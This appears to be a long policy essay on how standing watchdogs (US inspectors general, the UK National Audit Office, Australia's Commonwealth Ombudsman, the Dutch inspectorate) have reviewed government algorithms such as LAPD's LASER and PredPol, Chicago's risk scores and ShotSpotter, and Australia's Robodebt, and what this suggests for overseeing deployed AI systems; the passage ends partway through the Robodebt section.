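# Lessons from inspectors general for ongoing oversight of deployed AI systems

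## What inspectors general, ombudsmen and audit offices can do

Most democracies have permanent bodies that examine the rest of the government. Some audit accounts, some investigate citizens' complaints, and others visit prisons or schools to see how the staff work. Their names and legal footings vary, but all can be called "standing watchdogs" because each has legal powers to examine other public bodies and continues to operate after a particular inquiry ends, unlike a commission of inquiry, which disbands once it has reported.

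Government agencies in the United States, Australia, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands use algorithms and AI to pick out suspected fraud, stop benefit payments, direct police patrols and estimate whether an offender will reoffend. Standing watchdogs now examine these systems as well as the officials who work in the agencies. Their experience is relevant to the newer question of who should check the models of frontier AI companies, the private developers of the most capable general-purpose AI, once those models are in use. Any answer that borrows from auditors or inspectors general has to start from the powers they actually have. They can usually read almost anything an agency holds, but they have almost no power to give it orders.

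### Four kinds of watchdog

An inspector general works inside a single agency or city. For example, the inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals for former members of the armed forces, audits and investigates only that department. Under the U.S. Code's *Establishment and purpose of Offices of Inspector General*, federal inspectors general must keep both the agency head and Congress, which funds the agency, "fully and currently informed" about problems and progress in correcting them.

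An ombudsman investigates complaints about government. Someone in Australia whose benefit payments stop without explanation can complain for free to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who covers federal departments. AustLII's *Complaining about Commonwealth Decision Making*, an online legal guide, describes the Ombudsman as responsible to Parliament and not an advocate for either side.

An audit office checks public spending and performance on behalf of a parliament or congress. Britain's is the National Audit Office, led by the Comptroller and Auditor General. Its staff certify departments' accounts and carry out value-for-money examinations, which assess how economically, efficiently and effectively a body has used its resources. The office's *NAO annual report and accounts 2025-26* records 413 certifications and 61 value-for-money reports in the year.

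An inspectorate supervises how public services in one field do their work. The Dutch Inspectorate of Justice and Security, for instance, looks at the police, the prisons and the probation service. It examines professional practice, whereas an auditor starts with money and an ombudsman with a complaint.

A launch evaluator, who tests a system before or at its release, works with the system and a set of test inputs, while a standing watchdog works with complaints, emails between staff, records of real decisions about people, and the law in force on the day of each decision.

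An Australian case shows why oversight needs to continue after launch. In 2018 the government introduced the Targeted Compliance Framework, a largely automated system that penalises job seekers who miss required tasks such as appointments. The law then required officials to reduce or cancel the payments of people who persistently failed to meet these requirements without a reasonable excuse. In April 2022 Parliament made this decision discretionary, so officials had to consider the person's circumstances first. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) describes how the computer went on cancelling payments as before. A launch evaluation in 2018 could not have found this fault, because it did not exist until the law changed. However, a watchdog that examines systems in use tends to find problems after they have caused harm, while a good launch evaluation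 can stop a bad system before it affects anyone.

### The life of a review

Most ombudsman work begins with a complaint. Financial audits happen every year because the law requires them, whether or not anyone suspects a problem. Legislatures also ask for reviews. The UK auditor must consider proposals from the Committee of Public Accounts, a committee of MPs, but may decline them. Watchdogs also choose some subjects themselves.

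Triggers for an investigation often overlap. On 4 December 2024 the head of the Australian employment department told the Ombudsman about the automatic cancellations. Two days later the Australian Council of Social Service, a welfare lobby group, raised concerns, and around the same time the press was reporting other failures in the same system. The Ombudsman then opened an investigation. In this case one of the agencies responsible for the fault formally reported it, but an oversight body can't rely on that happening.

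**Access.** Next the watchdog asks for records and interviews staff. The law rarely prevents this. All jurisdictions in Australia and New Zealand give their auditors-general access to documents, systems and people. The Victorian Auditor-General's Office's *Access and Disclosure* (2024) reports that the legislation contains no exclusions and that attempts to restrict access come from officials. However, auditors can only ask for what they know about. After a leak of personal data about Afghans, the British Ministry of Defence had to write to the Committee of Public Accounts in March 2026. According to HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes*, the ministry recognised the importance of "timely and transparent engagement" with the auditor on all material liabilities.

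**Draft findings and agency response.** The agency sees a draft before publication. The National Audit Office's *Request for information about NAO Recommendations Tracker* (2024), a reply to a student's questions, explains that in Britain the audited body may comment on the draft's factual accuracy and presentation, including its recommendations, and the Comptroller and Auditor General decides the final wording. This stage catches errors, and it also gives the agency early warning and a chance to argue for a weaker finding. Some watchdogs print the agency's reply in full. In *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework*, the two agencies' responses fill roughly the last 30 of 72 pages.

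When a US inspector general sends an agency head a recommendation in final form, the inspector general must post the document online within three days and also send it to the congressional committees concerned. In Britain, the Committee of Public Accounts holds hearings on many of the National Audit Office's reports (the office supported 57 sessions in 2025-26). The government then responds to each of the committee's recommendations and gives a date for each one it has carried out.

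**Follow-up.** A recommendation stays open until the watchdog accepts that the agency has carried it out. Twice a year, National Audit Office (NAO) teams send each audited body a spreadsheet of every recommendation since 2019. The body records whether it accepts each one, how far it has got and when it expects to finish, with some evidence. Auditors then fill in a last column, headed "NAO confirmation", and the NAO publishes the results in its *Recommendations tracker*. The auditors avoid telling departments how to carry out a recommendation, because they might later have to audit their own advice.

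US law sets deadlines for acting on an inspector general's audit recommendations. The agency head must decide what to do about each recommendation within six months of the audit report and finish doing it within twelve. If the agency misses the second deadline, the inspector general must list the matter in every regular report to Congress until the work is complete.

### Powers of US inspectors general

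The Inspector General Act of 1978 is the founding statute for the federal offices, and since 2022 its text has been in title 5 of the U.S. Code, *Government Organization and Employees*. It gives each inspector general timely access to all records, documents "or other materials" that are available to the agency and relate to its programmes. No other law limits this access unless it does so expressly and names the inspector general. The wording looks broad enough to cover source code, training data and logs, provided the agency has them.

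When a contractor holds the records, an inspector general can issue a subpoena, a legally binding demand that a federal court will enforce. The general subpoena power covers documents, electronic data and physical things. Inspectors general cannot use it to compel testimony, though they may take sworn statements. They also cannot subpoena a federal agency. If an agency unreasonably refuses a request, the statutory remedy is a report to the agency's head, which is of limited use when the head is responsible for the refusal.

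The strong access clause comes from U.S. Congress' *Inspector General Empowerment Act of 2016*. *IG Independence Protected by Passage of Empowerment Act*, by the American non-profit Project On Government Oversight (POGO), reports that from 2010 the Justice Department and other agencies vetted and redacted sensitive documents before inspectors general could see them. The 2016 Act made clear that inspectors general have a right to all documents, with narrow exceptions. One covers grand jury material. Another lets the Secretary of Energy withhold nuclear secrets and intelligence on national security grounds. The Secretary must then give the inspector general written reasons within seven days, and the inspector general must send Congress a statement on the matter within a further thirty days.

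The same Act contains two provisions that help with auditing algorithms. Inspectors general may compare an agency's computer records with other databases without the privacy-law procedures that normally govern such matching. They may also collect information for a review, such as through a survey, without the clearance that federal paperwork rules otherwise require. Both provisions make it easier to do a recalculation, in which a watchdog computes a system's outputs from the data and formulas instead of relying on the agency's account.

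The U.S. Code's *Government Organization and Employees* requires every inspector general to complete a report twice a year, by 30 April and 31 October. The agency head must send it to Congress within thirty days and may attach comments. Each report includes significant problems, earlier recommendations that the agency has not completed, and any attempt by the agency to interfere with the office, such as by restricting its budget or delaying its access to information.

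An inspector general's fastest formal tool is the "seven-day letter", which is meant for emergencies. An inspector general who learns of "particularly serious or flagrant" problems must report them immediately to the agency head, who must send the report to the relevant committees of Congress within seven calendar days, with any comments. This can alert legislators to a dangerous AI system within a week, possibly while it is still running.

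### Powers of the UK Comptroller and Auditor General

The British auditor's independence rests on an unusual constitutional status. Under the *Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011*, the Comptroller and Auditor General is an officer of the House of Commons and not a servant of the Crown, so no minister is the auditor's superior. The Act also gives the auditor "complete discretion" over whether and how to carry out a value-for-money examination. In practice, the auditor decides whether, when and how many examinations take place, according to the National Audit Office's *The Comptroller and Auditor General's powers* (2016).

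Two statutes give the auditor access to documents. For value-for-money work, section 8 of the 1983 audit Act, in *Part II Economy, Efficiency and Effectiveness Examinations*, gives the auditor a right to see the documents he or she reasonably requires, at all reasonable times, and to get explanations from whoever holds them. For the yearly audit of accounts, the *Government Resources and Accounts Act 2000* gives a similar right over documents relating to a department's accounts, including those held by outside firms that compile or handle the department's financial records.

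The auditor's right to documents for value-for-money examinations covers only those in the custody or under the control of the body under examination, or of a body it funds. If a private supplier keeps the technical details of a model to itself, the auditor can obtain only what the department's contract allows the department to demand. The *National Audit Act 1983* also bars the auditor from questioning the merits of policy objectives. An auditor can report that a fraud-detection model wastes money or that nobody has measured its errors, but not whether the government should pursue benefit fraud in that way at all, which is a question for Parliament.

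### Powers of the Australian Commonwealth Ombudsman

The Ombudsman can begin an "own-motion" investigation without receiving a complaint. According to AustLII's guide, this typically happens where a problem looks systemic. The power is close to essential for automated systems, because people affected by a faulty calculation often cannot tell that it was faulty and so do not complain.

The Ombudsman's investigative powers are stronger than the office's gentle reputation suggests. According to the Queensland Law Handbook (2016), the Ombudsman can order people to answer questions on oath, demand written answers and documents, and enter premises occupied by a department to inspect papers there, though most investigations are fairly informal.

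Two definitions in the *Ombudsman Act 1976* extend what the Ombudsman can investigate. When a contractor's employee does something for a department under contract, the law generally treats it as the department's own action, so a department cannot avoid investigation of a decision by outsourcing it. "Action" also includes a failure or refusal to act, such as when a department knows its software is wrong and leaves it running.

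At the end of an investigation, the Ombudsman can form a statutory opinion about the conduct. Section 15 of the Act lists several kinds of fault, including conduct that was unreasonable, unjust or oppressive. The most serious-sounding is conduct that was "contrary to law". The Ombudsman reached that opinion about both agencies in the job-seeker case in August 2025 and made seven recommendations. Such an opinion is not a court judgment, and it does not reverse cancellations or lead to back-payment unless the agencies act.

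### Advice without orders

None of the three officials just described can order an agency to switch a system off, fine it, or force it to accept a recommendation. There are exceptions in fields such as workplace safety, where the law lets some inspectorates issue orders or penalties. In the United States, an inspector general's agents may carry firearms and arrest people for federal crimes if the Attorney General authorizes it, but the office cannot make its agency stop using a piece of software.

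Defenders of the arrangement answer that publicity and repetition make up for the missing powers. The Hobart Community Legal Service (2017) describes the usual steps for Tasmania's state ombudsman, who takes an ignored recommendation to the minister, then to the premier, and finally to both houses of the state parliament. It calls publicity the ombudsman's "ultimate sanction". Publicity works by embarrassing people who have careers and budgets to protect. Repetition adds to the pressure, because an official who dismisses a finding this year can expect to have to explain it next year. There is also a principled case for weak powers, which is that a watchdog that gave orders would share responsibility for the results and would be a poor judge of them afterwards.

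British figures provide some evidence that audit offices bring about change. The government accepted or partially accepted 96% of the National Audit Office's recommendations in 2025-26, and 72% of senior officials in audited bodies agreed that the office helps bring about beneficial change. However, accepting a recommendation doesn't mean the government carried it out, and the second figure measures officials' opinions rather than results.

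The objection has force here because an agency can agree to a recommendation and then delay. Under American law, "final action" on a recommendation means completing whatever management has decided is necessary, so a decision that nothing is necessary counts as final action. An agency that agrees and then misses the twelve-month limit faces no penalty beyond another entry in a semiannual report.

An auditor can also repeat the same finding for decades. In the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026), the auditor qualified the accounts of the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays British benefits, for the 38th year because of fraud and error. A qualified opinion is a formal statement that part of the accounts falls short, in this case because too much of the spending did not go where Parliament intended. The report also covers a smaller dispute that began in 2018-19. When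 claimants misreport income from another benefit, the department sometimes records the mistake as theirs even though its own files hold the correct figure. The auditor has said every year that this is official error, but the department has not changed its classification.

Overpayments of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, fell from 9.7% to 8.5% of spending on it in the latest year. Most of the fall came from less fraud over earnings, and it is hard to tell how much the auditor contributed. But yearly audits have clearly created a public record of the problem that no government has been able to drop.

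Just Security's *The Nuts and Bolts of Enforcing AI Guardrails*, an essay on US federal rules for AI, doubts that inspectors general can meaningfully oversee how agencies use AI, because they suffer from poor management and chronic staff shortages and tend to confine themselves to internal and technical matters. The essay's own budget figures slightly complicate this argument. The Department of Homeland Security requested $233 million for its inspector general, over twenty times the $9.9 million it requested for the new office of its chief AI officer, which is in charge of the AI rules.

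### The parts of independence

A watchdog's independence depends on who appoints its head, who can remove that person, who sets the budget, who hires the staff and who controls publication. Assessing each of these separately is more useful than labeling the watchdog independent or not, because an office can be protected from interference in one of these areas and exposed in another.

| | US federal inspector general | UK Comptroller and Auditor General | Australian Commonwealth Ombudsman | Dutch Inspectorate of Justice and Security |
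|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Inside one agency | Officer of the House of Commons | Separate statutory office | Inside the ministry |
| Appointment | President, with Senate consent | Monarch, after a Commons vote | Governor-General | Government |
| Removal | President, with 30 days' notice and reasons | Monarch, at the request of both Houses | Governor-General, at the request of both Houses | Government, as employer |
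| Budget | Passes through the agency head; separate line for Congress to see | Commission of MPs | Parliament's yearly appropriation | Ministry's budget |
| Staff | Inspector general hires | National Audit Office, a separate body | Public servants working for the Ombudsman | Ministry civil servants |
| Publication | Inspector general posts recommendations | Auditor has the last word on the text | Ombudsman reports publicly and to Parliament | Reports go to the minister and become public |

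US law requires the President to choose inspectors general without regard to political affiliation, based on integrity and proven ability in fields such as auditing, law or investigations. The law does not list technical knowledge of software. Under the British procedure, the Prime Minister can propose a candidate only with the agreement of the chair of the Committee of Public Accounts, who is by convention an opposition MP, so the opposition has a say in the choice.

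The weak point of the American model is that the President can dismiss an inspector general, even though an agency head may not stop an inspector general's audit, investigation or subpoena. The President must first give both Houses of Congress thirty days' written notice with "detailed and case-specific reasons" (Congressional Research Service, 2025). President Trump did not give this notice when he dismissed a group of inspectors general in January 2025. The British auditor serves a single ten-year term and cannot be reappointed, so has no reason to seek favour for a second term. The auditor leaves early only by resigning or if both Houses of Parliament ask the monarch for the auditor's removal.

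A US inspector general sends a budget request to the agency head, who folds it into the agency's own proposal. As a safeguard, the President's budget must disclose the inspector general's original request, and it must include the inspector general's comments if the proposed sum would substantially inhibit the work. In Britain, according to Ungovr's *National Audit Office*, a comparative profile of the institution, the Public Accounts Commission, not the government, sets the office's budget. The commission is a group of nine MPs, and none of the seven appointed by the House is a minister.

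The National Audit Office's *Governance of the NAO* describes a further division of responsibility, in which a statutory board oversees the office and the Comptroller and Auditor General alone decides matters of audit judgement. Under the 2011 Act, the Comptroller may not take up a Crown appointment, or work for a body whose accounts the office audits, for two years after leaving the post. This removes one reason to be lenient with a possible future employer.

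## Police prediction in Los Angeles and gunshot detection in Chicago

American police departments were early users of prediction software, and inspectors general in Los Angeles and Chicago have examined how officers used it. The Los Angeles inspector general works for the Board of Police Commissioners, a civilian panel that oversees the police department, so does not answer to the chief of police. Chicago's inspector general covers the whole city government and has a separate section for public safety.

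### How the Los Angeles review began

The Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD) and a research firm designed Operation LASER, short for Los Angeles Strategic Extraction and Restoration, to reduce gun and gang violence. The designers compared it to laser surgery, with violent offenders as the tumours. The department deployed it in Newton, one of the city's 21 police areas, in September 2011 and had extended it to 16 areas by 2018. One part, the Chronic Offender Program, listed people for officers to follow up on. The other marked "LASER Zones", where patrol officers were to spend their spare time on duty.

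PredPol is a commercial program that analyses ten years of crime records and draws boxes, about 500 feet on each side, where it predicts crime in the next 12 hours. It holds no information about individuals. The LAPD began using it in 2011 and applied it to thefts of and from vehicles.

Campaigners argued that both programmes sent more police into Black and Latino neighbourhoods. The MoveOn petition *LAPD Must Rescind Predictive Policing programs PredPol and Operation LASER Immediately!* asked the commission to scrap them and order an audit by the inspector general, Mark Smith. The campaign group Stop LAPD Spying Coalition and the American Civil Liberties Union spoke at a special meeting of the commission in July 2018. Courthouse News Service reported that privacy advocates crowded a hearing in August to demand a thorough review. The commission ordered one on 14 August.

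The result was the Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies*, dated 12 March 2019, so the time to finding for LASER was seven and a half years. Smith's staff had access to every database connected with the programmes and interviewed officers and analysts in eight areas. When they asked for the programmes' rules, the department produced two documents on selecting and following up Chronic Offenders, plus some slides. The staff found no formal order or manual.

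### The Chronic Offender score

Analysts in each area read arrest reports and the cards that officers fill in after stopping people. They picked out people linked to violence or guns and gave each one points. Under the original rule, a person received:

- 5 points for being a gang member
- 5 points for being on parole or probation
- 5 points for any earlier arrest with a handgun
- 5 points for any violent crime on their record
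- 1 point for every "quality police contact" in the last two years

The documents did not define a "quality contact." Officers explained that it meant a stop connected with an incident in which someone had a gun.

In 2017 the department changed how it assigned points for violence and guns. A person now received 5 points for each arrest for a violent crime in the last two years, and 5 for each incident in that period in which they used a gun.

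A hypothetical gang member is on probation. In the past two years, officers have arrested him for three violent crimes, two of them robberies with a handgun. He also has three quality contacts from incidents in which someone else had the gun.

| | Original rule | 2017 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Gang member | 5 | 5 |
| On probation | 5 | 5 |
| Three violent arrests | 5 | 15 |
| Handgun in two of them | 5 | 10 |
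| Three quality contacts | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **23** | **38** |

Suppose another gang member on probation lives in the same area. His only violent arrest was for a robbery with a handgun ten years ago, but he has four quality contacts. He has 24 points under the original rule, which puts him above the man with three recent arrests, but only 14 under the 2017 rule, which puts him far below. The original rule gave the same number of points for one violent arrest as for ten, so among people who met all four of the 5-point conditions, only the number of police contacts affected the order.

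The 2017 rule also let scores fall further. If the first man stayed on probation but went two years without an arrest or a contact, his total would drop from 23 to 20 under the original rule and from 38 to 10 under the 2017 rule.

The 12 people with the highest totals went on the area's list, and from 2017 each area also had to name five to ten back-ups. The list had no minimum score, so a quiet area had to include people whose totals would have been far too low for the list in a violent area. Smith recommended that the department stop requiring a minimum number of names.

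For each listed person, analysts could produce a bulletin with a photograph, address, vehicles and arrest history for officers to see at roll call. The department suggested that officers send the person a letter, check for warrants or knock on the person's door. The approved bulletin included a warning that its contents alone did not justify a stop or an arrest, but one area's version included an instruction to stop the person.

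### Who was on the lists

Many areas did not follow the scoring rule, so it mattered less than it appeared to. Of the eight areas that Smith's staff visited, two did not use points. Five took informal suggestions from officers, and three of those five areas calculated the points afterwards to enter the person in the database. Three areas included people who had only been arrested for property crimes. Analysts often had sensible local reasons for these choices, but nobody at headquarters checked them.

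The database listed 637 people, 234 of them marked as active. Altogether, 112 people had a score of zero, apparently because officers had suggested them and no one had calculated any points. Analysts switched people between active and inactive with a checkbox that recorded no date, so Smith's staff could not work out how long anyone had been on a list.

Only 255 people had scores broken down by category. Among them, 44% had at most one violent arrest, and about half had no gun-related arrests. These figures probably undercount some people's arrests. Smith's staff calculated the number of arrests by dividing the points by five, but the original rule gave at most 5 points for violence however many arrests a person had, and the 2017 rule ignored anything older than two years. Courthouse News Service's *LAPD Says It Will Dump Data-Driven Policing Tools* reported that almost half of those listed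 had never had a gun-related arrest, but the data don't establish that.

The inspector general's staff found better evidence of bad selection when they looked more closely at 101 active cases, chosen from the highest and lowest scores in each area. They compared the database with bulletins and other police records, which was the closest they came to a recalculation. They found people who were already in custody, people with only non-violent arrests, and totals that looked too high or too low. They received no bulletin for 42 of the 101 cases, partly because the department had no rule about keeping bulletins.

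Being listed led to little or no police contact for most people. Almost 30% had no follow-up entries in the database and another 18% had one. When officers tried to contact someone on the list, including through parole and probation checks, they failed to find the person about 70% of the time. Even among the 14 people with the most entries, Smith's staff could attribute only 12 face-to-face contacts to LASER. The true effect may have been larger, because the staff could not tell whether the programme had prompted the activity in about half of all entries.

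The database had no field for race, so Smith's staff looked up the race of the people in the active cases. About 53% were Latino and 31% were Black, compared with 49% and 34% of people whom the LAPD had arrested for violent crimes since 2012. The racial makeup of the lists was therefore similar to that of the arrests. However, the coalition had complained that the arrests and stops themselves resulted from racial profiling, and a comparison with arrest figures cannot test that.

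### Why the inspector general could not judge PredPol

The department called the time that officers spent in a target location "dosage". It recorded 138,498 hours of dosage in LASER Zones in 2018, but for 51% of those hours the car was out of service, which usually meant it was parked and empty. Three zones had been drawn around police buildings, so the system counted cars in the station car park as dosage. These cars may have accounted for up to a third of the year's total.

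The department had two records of the time officers spent in PredPol boxes, and they disagreed. One relied on officers to enter a code when they arrived in a box and close it when they left. The other tracked their cars by satellite. In the Devonshire area, the codes added up to 3,877 hours in a year, while the tracking system showed 901. In Harbor, the codes added up to 9 hours, while the tracking system showed 373.

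The department's main dashboard showed that PredPol dosage rose by 41% from 2017 to 2018 while vehicle-related crime fell by 3%. Those figures could have been used to defend the software, but Smith's staff compared the dashboard with PredPol's own site, found that the two did not match, and abandoned more detailed analysis of whether extra patrol time was associated with less crime.

They did look at tracking data for one month, January 2019. Officers made 24,247 visits to PredPol boxes, and about 74% of these lasted less than a minute, so most were probably cars driving through. The most-visited box, with 458 visits, contained a police building. Five visits apparently lasted more than ten hours, although according to their logs, the officers were elsewhere for much of that time.

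Even with accurate hours, an evaluator would still need to know how much crime would have happened without the patrols. They can't work that out from city-wide totals, because crime rises and falls for many other reasons. In the LASER Zones, for example, violent crime fell by 5% in 2018, but it also fell by 4% outside them.

A controlled experiment can deal with this problem, and researchers had run one on PredPol. They compared the software's predictions with those of human crime analysts in Los Angeles and Kent, England. In Los Angeles, patrols guided by the software reduced expected crime by 7.4%, about twice the reduction from patrols guided by analysts. Graduate students at the University of California, Los Angeles, told the commission that this research was not objective because its author, the anthropologist Jeff Brantingham, had co-created PredPol. Even if the result is right, it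 comes from a trial in three areas of the city and does not show that the software still worked years later, when most visits lasted under a minute.

### What ended LASER and PredPol

The Chronic Offender Program had stopped operating long before Smith reported. After the July 2018 meeting, the department told its areas to suspend data entry, and in August it stopped issuing the lists. The public did not learn of this until March 2019, according to the Los Angeles Times article *LAPD ends another data-driven crime program touted to target violent offenders* (2019). Smith's report therefore cannot have caused the suspension. His office had spoken at the July meeting, but public protest is the more likely cause.

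The report may have stopped the programme from coming back. When it came out, the department was working on a revised version of the programme with narrower selection and a right of appeal. Within a month, Police Chief Michel Moore told the commission in a memo that he would end the programme. KFI AM 640's *LAPD Chief to Outline New Data Policies* (2019) describes the memo as a response to the audit, while Government Technology's *LAPD to Halt Some Data Programs After Critical Audit* attributes the decision equally to the audit and to criticism from privacy groups.

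The report most clearly influenced the LASER Zones, which were still in use when it appeared. The commissioners discussed the report on 9 April 2019 and questioned whether the programmes worked. The next day Moore and other leaders ended LASER altogether, and a spokesman explained that the data were "inconsistent", which was Smith's main finding. Smith had recommended written guidelines, better records, regular public reports and independent evaluation, but not closure, and had praised the department's "proactive approach". At the time, protesters were filling the commission's meetings and the coalition was suing for records.

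PredPol lasted another year. At the April meeting a commissioner, Dale Bonner, asked why the department would not pause it until someone had evaluated it, and Moore replied that a pause would put officers at a disadvantage. In October 2019 the department announced a new oversight unit, a manual and periodic reports on outcomes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *LAPD changing controversial program that uses data* (2019). It also told officers to stop logging their time in the boxes, which removed a source of error but also one of the few ways to check whether officers had gone where the software sent them. The commission's president asked Smith to keep monitoring the programme.

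In a memo on 15 April 2020, the police ended their use of PredPol immediately, citing the city's finances during the pandemic. Hamid Khan of the coalition told BuzzFeed News that campaigners had forced the decision. The financial explanation is a little odd because the company was supplying the software free in 2019, but that arrangement may have been ending. The memo mentioned a freeze on new contracts, and The Next Web's *LAPD ditches predictive policing program accused of racial bias* (2020) quotes Moore on projected costs of "hundreds of thousands of dollars". A program with no proven benefit is also easier to cut, though Moore did not say so.

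### Chicago's risk scores

Chicago's police had a much larger list. From 2012 they used models built by the Illinois Institute of Technology to estimate how likely a person was to shoot someone or be shot in the next 18 months. Everyone arrested in a four-year period received a score, whether or not they had any history of violence, so the list could include someone arrested for speeding but not a gunshot victim with no arrests. By July 2018, 399,412 people had scores.

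The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) covers the last two of the six versions. The office's staff analysed police dashboards, arrest reports and public data, and interviewed police officers and the model's chief developer. They found that the police did not update the scores from August 2016 to January 2019, so a person arrested for a shooting in 2017 would have kept the old score or had none.

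Officers also misunderstood what the scores meant. One district commander estimated that about 95% of people with a score were gang members or associates, but the police's own data listed 16.3% as confirmed gang members. Senior staff told the inspector general that no outside agency could see the scores, but the police had shared them with the county sheriff, the county prosecutor and sometimes the mayor's office. An examiner who relied only on interviews would have wrongly reported that no outside agency had access.

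The police could not show that the models worked, partly because they kept replacing them. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation, evaluated the first version. When it published the results, the police announced that they were already using the fifth. Nobody evaluated versions two to five. People who test other frequently updated software can face the same problem.

The police told the inspector general in August 2019 that they would shut the programme down, and did so on 1 November, after its federal funding had run out. The advisory appeared in January 2020, more than seven years after the first scores and too late to protect anyone from the live system. The inspector general still asked the police to delete the scores from their databases, cut off other agencies' access and remove references to the models from their orders.

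### ShotSpotter alerts

ShotSpotter uses a network of microphones to detect gunfire. An algorithm flags suspicious sounds and estimates where they came from. A company employee then listens to the recording, and the police receive an alert if the employee thinks the sound was a gunshot. In August 2018, Chicago began a three-year, $33 million contract with the company.

*The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021), by the Chicago Office of Inspector General, examined all 50,176 alerts to which the city sent officers between January 2020 and May 2021. It used the outcomes that officers reported to the emergency dispatch centre. Officers recorded a crime that probably involved a gun in 4,556 cases, which is 9.1% of all the alerts and 10.9% of the 41,830 with a recorded outcome.

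Even if all 8,346 alerts without a recorded outcome had led to evidence of a gun crime, the share of alerts that produced such evidence would rise only to about 26%. The figure for street stops is less certain. The inspector general's staff could match only 1,056 alerts, or 2.1%, to a report of officers stopping someone, and officers recovered a gun in 152 of those cases. Matching depended on a ten-digit event number that officers often shortened to its last five digits, and some stops had a different number.

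To find these missing stops, the staff searched officers' written accounts for mentions of ShotSpotter. They read a random sample of 72 reports that had no matching alert. In ten of them, officers had cited the frequency of alerts in the neighbourhood, rather than a particular alert, as a reason to stop or search someone. Officers searched one man partly because of the number of alerts nearby. He had also made a rude gesture at them and had something heavy in his pocket. They found no weapon. Testing the microphones before launch could not have revealed this use of the alerts.

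The company replied that its system was 97% accurate, according to Campus Safety's *Accuracy of ShotSpotter Gunshot Detection in Question* (2021). This does not contradict the inspector general, whose staff measured what officers found, not whether the microphones had detected a gunshot. A real shot may leave no victim, witness or shell casing. The police records cannot confirm the company's figure either, because officers who arrive at an empty street cannot tell whether the noise was a gunshot or a firework.

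The police later argued in a report that officers reached the scene faster after a ShotSpotter alert than after an emergency call. South Side Weekly showed the report to eight professors, who said it lacked key statistical measures. Several also doubted the response times it gave.

The two cities' inspectors general treated missing evidence differently. Smith warned against drawing strong conclusions from the Los Angeles figures, and this left the police free to continue with PredPol. Chicago's inspector general concluded that if the police had successes that their records didn't show, their record-keeping was "obstructing a meaningful analysis". The police would have to demonstrate the system's value to justify keeping it. Chicago's approach is better where an agency controls both the tool and the records, because the Los Angeles approach lets the agency benefit from keeping bad records.

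Abandoning gunshot detection risks losing a useful tool. Jillian Carr and Jennifer Doleac (2016), whose work the inspector general cites, found that residents of Washington, DC, called 911 about only 12.4% of gunfire incidents, so microphones could alert police to many shootings they would otherwise miss. But Dennis Mares and Emily Blackburn (2020), whom the inspector general also cites, found that police responses to reported gunshots in St. Louis rose by 80% after the city installed ShotSpotter, with no significant reduction in crime.

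Lawyers at the MacArthur Justice Center published a similar analysis of Chicago's dispatch data in May 2021, three months before the inspector general. They found that 85.6% of responses to alerts led to no criminal case report. The inspector general added the stop reports and the officers' explanations.

Chicago kept using ShotSpotter for just over three years after the inspector general's report. It stopped on 22 September 2024, according to the city's *Violence Reduction* data page. Eight months before the report, the city had extended the contract to August 2023. The report contained no recommendations, so there was nothing for the police to accept or reject, or for anyone to follow up.

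## Automated welfare decisions in Australia

The Commonwealth Ombudsman has investigated two automated systems that wrongly took money from people on benefits. Robodebt, which ran from 2015 to 2019, demanded repayment of debts that many people did not owe. The Targeted Compliance Framework (TCF), the penalty system for job seekers, cancelled payments without a decision that the law had begun to require. Both systems followed fixed rules that officials had written, and neither used machine learning. A lawyer could in principle have found either fault by comparing the rules with the statute.

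### False debts from averaged income

Centrelink, the government's benefits service, adjusts each fortnightly payment for what the person earned in that fortnight. The tax office holds totals that employers report for a whole year or period of employment. Robodebt compared these totals with Centrelink's earnings records. If someone did not supply fortnightly figures, the software divided the tax office's total equally between the fortnights and treated each share as the person's income for that fortnight.

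A hypothetical casual worker stays on one employer's books all year. For 13 fortnights she has no shifts, reports no income and correctly receives the full benefit. In each of the other 13 she earns $2,000 and claims no benefit. She earns $26,000 for the year, an average of $1,000 a fortnight. In this simplified version of the real rules, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100 a fortnight.

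| | Actual income | Averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Income in each fortnight on benefits | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit to repay for each fortnight | $0 | $450 |
| Debt for 13 fortnights | $0 | $5,850 |

If she did not reply to the letters, the software would also add a 10% recovery fee, bringing the bill to $6,435. The method is reliable only for people who earn the same amount every fortnight, and many people on benefits have earnings that vary.

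Centrelink had compared its records with tax data for years before Robodebt, but its staff checked the results. They found about 300,000 discrepancies a year, investigated the 20,000 or so that looked most serious, and could require employers to supply the missing figures. Under Robodebt, people had to find their own evidence, sometimes from as far back as 2010. The department planned about 783,000 Robodebt reviews for 2016–17. The scheme recovered more than $750 million from almost 400,000 people, according to Canberra Daily's *Revealed*.

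### What the Ombudsman examined in 2017

The online system started in July 2016. Between November and January, the Ombudsman's office received 241 complaints about debts the system had raised, and opened an own-motion investigation. Richard Glenn, the acting Ombudsman, published the results in April 2017, nine months after the system started. This was quicker than the seven and a half years in Los Angeles, but the report missed the most important fault.

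The investigators visited the Department of Human Services, which ran Centrelink, and received briefings and key documents. Glenn (2017), in *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system*, criticised how the department introduced the system. The department's letters left out the phone number of the team that handled the debts, and many people did not realise that the software would average their income if they left gaps. Glenn's eight recommendations included clearer letters, more help for vulnerable people and an evaluation before any expansion.

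Glenn did not comment on the policy behind the scheme or on the department's use of debt collectors. To check accuracy, his staff examined the system's business rules, the written instructions that the software carries out. He was satisfied that the debts were accurate "based on the information which is available" to the department when it made the decision. By that test, the casual worker's $5,850 debt is accurate, because the software divided the right total by the right number of fortnights. Glenn acknowledged that averaging had overstated some debts, but he treated this as a problem of missing information. He didn't say whether the law allowed the department to use an average in place of that information.

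### What the departments withheld

Officials knew about the legal problem before the scheme began. In 2014 the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, had legal advice that averaging might not be consistent with social security law. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with strong legal powers, later traced what happened to this advice. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) reproduces the inquiry's findings.

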